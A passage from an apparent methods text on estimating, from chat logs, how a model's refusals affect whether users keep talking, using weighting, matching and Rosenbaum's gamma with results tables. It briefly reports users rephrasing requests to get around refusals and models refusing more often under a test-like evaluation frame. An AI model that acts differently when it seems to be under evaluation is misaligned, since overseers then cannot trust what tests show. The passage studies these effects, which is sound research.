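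Weighting makes the answered conversations resemble the refused ones. If $e$ is the probability of refusal for a given kind of prompt, each answered conversation gets a weight of $e/(1-e)$. The weight is 0.25 for mild prompts and 4 for risky ones, so the answered group counts as 20 mild and 80 risky conversations. Its continuation rate becomes 26%, ten points above the refused group's 16%.

Another approach is to predict how often the refused users would have continued after an answer. Doubly robust weighting combines the two. Let $\hat m_i$ be the predicted probability that user $i$ continues after an answer, $\hat e_i$ the predicted probability of refusal, and $n_T$ the number of refusals. The estimate is

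$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{n_T}\left[\sum_{\text{refused}}(Y_i-\hat m_i)-\sum_{\text{answered}}\frac{\hat e_i}{1-\hat e_i}(Y_i-\hat m_i)\right].$$

In the example, suppose the weights are correct but the prediction is an uninformative 30% for every prompt. The refused group is 14 points below its prediction and the weighted answered group is four points below, so the difference is still −10. Now suppose the predictions are correct but the weights are wrong. The answered conversations match their predictions on average, so their term is zero under any weights. The refused group is ten points below its prediction, so the estimate is again −10. The estimate is biased only if both the prediction model and the weighting model are wrong. Neither model can adjust for anything missing from the data.

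This formula comes from Kireyev's worked example, which reproduces the published result for GPT-4-Turbo. The formula in the main text estimates the average effect on all conversations, not just refused ones. To avoid overfitting, Kireyev makes each prediction with models trained on other conversations.

With 1,025 variables for each prompt, these predictions can be rough. The model refused nine of the ten conversations with the same *Encanto* prompt, but the estimated refusal probabilities for two of them were 56% and 50%. The answered conversation therefore received a weight of about 1, instead of the 9 implied by a 90% refusal rate.

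### What RAW found

Thirteen of the 19 cells had enough data to meet Kireyev's standards for precision. These are the estimated effects of a refusal on the chance that the user continues, in percentage points:

| Model and pool | Score matching | Close matching | Trimmed weighting | Doubly robust (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LMSYS** | | | | |
| Llama-13b (base model) | −4.1 | +1.5 | +0.1 | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) |
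| Vicuna-13b | −19.2 | −1.6 | −10.0 | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| Vicuna-33b | −32.8 | −12.8 | −10.4 | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| Koala-13b | −16.0 | −10.6 | −3.5 | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) |
| **WildChat, general** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | −7.6 | −8.0 | −7.0 | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −13.1 | −1.5 | +0.3 | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) |
| **WildChat, risky** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +6.1 | +7.0 | +9.5 | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) |
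| GPT-4o | −6.4 | −2.1 | −3.8 | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −14.1 | −6.2 | −4.8 | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −2.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | −14.7 | −30.6 | −14.8 | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023) | −15.3 | −11.9 | −14.4 | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024) | −18.9 | −3.8 | −10.8 | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |

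In seven of the 13 cells, a refusal significantly reduced the chance that the user continued, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six doubly robust estimates are indistinguishable from zero.

Adjusting for the prompt often made a large difference. Koala-13b's raw gap of −21 points shrank to −3, mainly because its refusals were to risky prompts whose users were less likely to continue whatever the response. The size of this reduction is uncertain because close matching gives an effect of −10.6. Kireyev emphasises that the close-matching and doubly robust estimates differ by a median of only 1.2 points, but they differ by more than five points in four of the 13 cells. Some of this disagreement is noise. For Vicuna-13b, if 20% of the 61 pairs were discordant, the standard error would be nearly six points, so the estimates of −1.6 and −7.1 are compatible.

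The strongest evidence comes from the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo. Close matching gives an estimate of −11.9 points, and keeping only matches between almost identical prompts, with a similarity of at least 0.99, gives −11.7. The estimate barely changed, which suggests that the remaining differences in wording don't account for much of it.

Llama-2-13b-chat had too little overlap between refused and answered prompts for a precise estimate. It refused 68% of its risky pool, and nearly half of the pool had a predicted refusal probability above 90%. The doubly robust estimate is −24.5 points, with an interval 23 points wide. Kireyev excludes this estimate from the main results and notes that the strictest models, whose refusals an operator may most want to study, can be the hardest to measure.

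GPT-3.5-turbo's positive estimate shows why standard errors should be clustered by user. Treating conversations as independent gives an interval from +6.0 to +10.3 points, but clustering makes the standard error 6.55 times as large. After a refusal, 41% of the next messages in this cell were empty, which made the model try again. Pairing conversations from different users lowered the close-matching estimate from +7.0 to +1.9 (95% interval −3.5 to +7.3). Kireyev attributes the positive estimate to persistent users, not to the model.

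Sending another message doesn't mean that a user is satisfied. Across the main cells, 58% of non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to get around the refusal. A user who resubmits the request in a new conversation counts as having left. This could explain part of the measured effect of refusals, because in the three largest risky cells, both conversations came from the same internet address in 77% to 84% of the close pairs. The study measures the effect only within one conversation, so it doesn't show whether users stopped using the service.

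Kireyev also draws stronger conclusions from some comparisons than the intervals support. The estimates for successive GPT-4 versions shrink from −17.4 to −9.8 points, but the standard error of that 7.6-point difference is about six points. The result for Llama-13b, the only base model, seems to fit the idea that refusals have a negative effect only after safety training. But when a different judge labelled the refusals, Llama-13b's estimate changed from +0.3 to a significant −2.4, and Vicuna-13b's shrank from −7.1 to −1.8 and was no longer significant.

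### When users choose the frame

Whether a model refuses a given prompt can be due to chance, but the sampling argument does not extend to framing, order or deployment context, because users and operators choose these. For example, people who say they are testing a model may be security researchers whose requests are more dangerous than other users' requests. An analyst who matches their prompts to others must assume that, within the caliper, the choice of frame is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome.

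The strength of this assumption depends on the outcome. A model responds only to what it receives, so a user's motives can affect whether it refuses only through the text, the attached material and the settings. A complete log contains all of these, but comparing them closely enough is difficult. If the outcome is what the user does next, motives affect it directly, and the log doesn't record them.

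*Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* addresses a related problem, in which an instruction used mostly on easy queries appears better than it is. It uses double machine learning, which predicts the score and the instruction's features from the query, then relates the remaining variation in the score to the remaining variation in the features. Its model ranked instructions on new queries more accurately than purely predictive models did. The method removes only the confounding that the query's embedding captures.

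The way an operator uses a prompt can leave the analyst without comparable conversations. If a company adds a safety notice to every prompt in its children's app and to none in its business product, the conversations with and without the notice may have no similar requests. If it adds the notice everywhere on 1 March, the analyst has to compare conversations from before and after that date, and the users and the model may also have changed. A company that expects to study such a notice could add it to a random half of conversations.

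### Rosenbaum's gamma

An analyst can't check a log for unrecorded differences, but can calculate how large they would have to be to overturn the result. Rosenbaum's gamma ($\Gamma$) is the largest factor by which a hidden difference could multiply one prompt's odds of having the evaluation frame, relative to its partner's. If exactly one prompt in the pair has that frame, each prompt's probability of being the one that has it lies between $1/(1+\Gamma)$ and $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$. When $\Gamma=1$, both limits are 50%, as in a randomised experiment.

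Take the 44 discordant pairs from the earlier table, in which 30 refusals occurred only under the evaluation frame and 14 only under the neutral one, and suppose they had come from logs. In the worst case, the prompt that the model refuses is always the one more likely to have the evaluation frame. If the frame has no effect, the one-sided p-value is then at most

$$\sum_{k=30}^{44}\binom{44}{k}\left(\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{44-k}.$$

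This is 0.011 when $\Gamma=1$ and reaches 0.05 when $\Gamma$ is about 1.2, so a hidden difference that raised the probability from 50% to 55% could be enough to overturn the result. Users who choose a test-like frame could easily differ from others by that much.

The threshold depends on the number of pairs as well as the strength of the association. With 300 discordant pairs in one direction and 140 in the other, it would be about 1.8. More pairs in the same proportion would bring it closer to the odds ratio of 2.14, but never above it.

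Kireyev treats a gamma of 3 or more as strong and reports that six of the 13 main cells exceed it under at least one kind of matching. But a high gamma doesn't make an estimate reliable if the matching leaves out an important difference between prompts. GPT-4o-mini's general-traffic cell has a gamma of 4.94 for its score-matching estimate of −13.1 points, but adjusting for what the prompts were about reduced the estimate to −1.0. Koala-13b's gamma of 3.13 also comes from score matching, and its doubly robust estimate isn't significant either.

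These values are based on McNemar's test, which also assumes the pairs are independent. In cells where the same users appear repeatedly, the p-values are probably too small and the gammas too large.

### Which prompts and users the estimate describes

A matched estimate applies only to the prompts that have a match. Roberts and colleagues call it the feasible effect, because researchers usually have to drop treated units that resemble no control. For Vicuna-13b, the 61 close pairs represent about 11% of the refusals. If the matched prompts are mostly templates or requests for stories, the estimate applies mostly to those kinds of prompts. Changing the caliper changes which prompts are matched as well as the bias, so a different estimate at a stricter caliper does not prove that the estimate at the looser caliper was biased.

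In a study like RAW, the relevant prompts are those a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. The estimate doesn't measure the effect of refusing a request that the model always refuses, and users may react differently to a refusal they expect.

Who the users are also matters. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and concluded that WildChat over-represents highly proficient users. Even among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing accounted for 21.6% of use in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, and programming for 14.5% and 5.1%. Effects may also vary between groups of users on one platform. A refusal by GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in the risky pool, although this difference could be due to chance (p is roughly 0.07 if the two samples are independent).

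An analyst should report how many prompts had a match and compare their topics, length and risk with those of the prompts left out. If story requests make up 60% of the matched prompts but 20% of the log, giving each matched story request less weight can correct the imbalance. Weighting cannot produce an estimate for a kind of request that has no matches.
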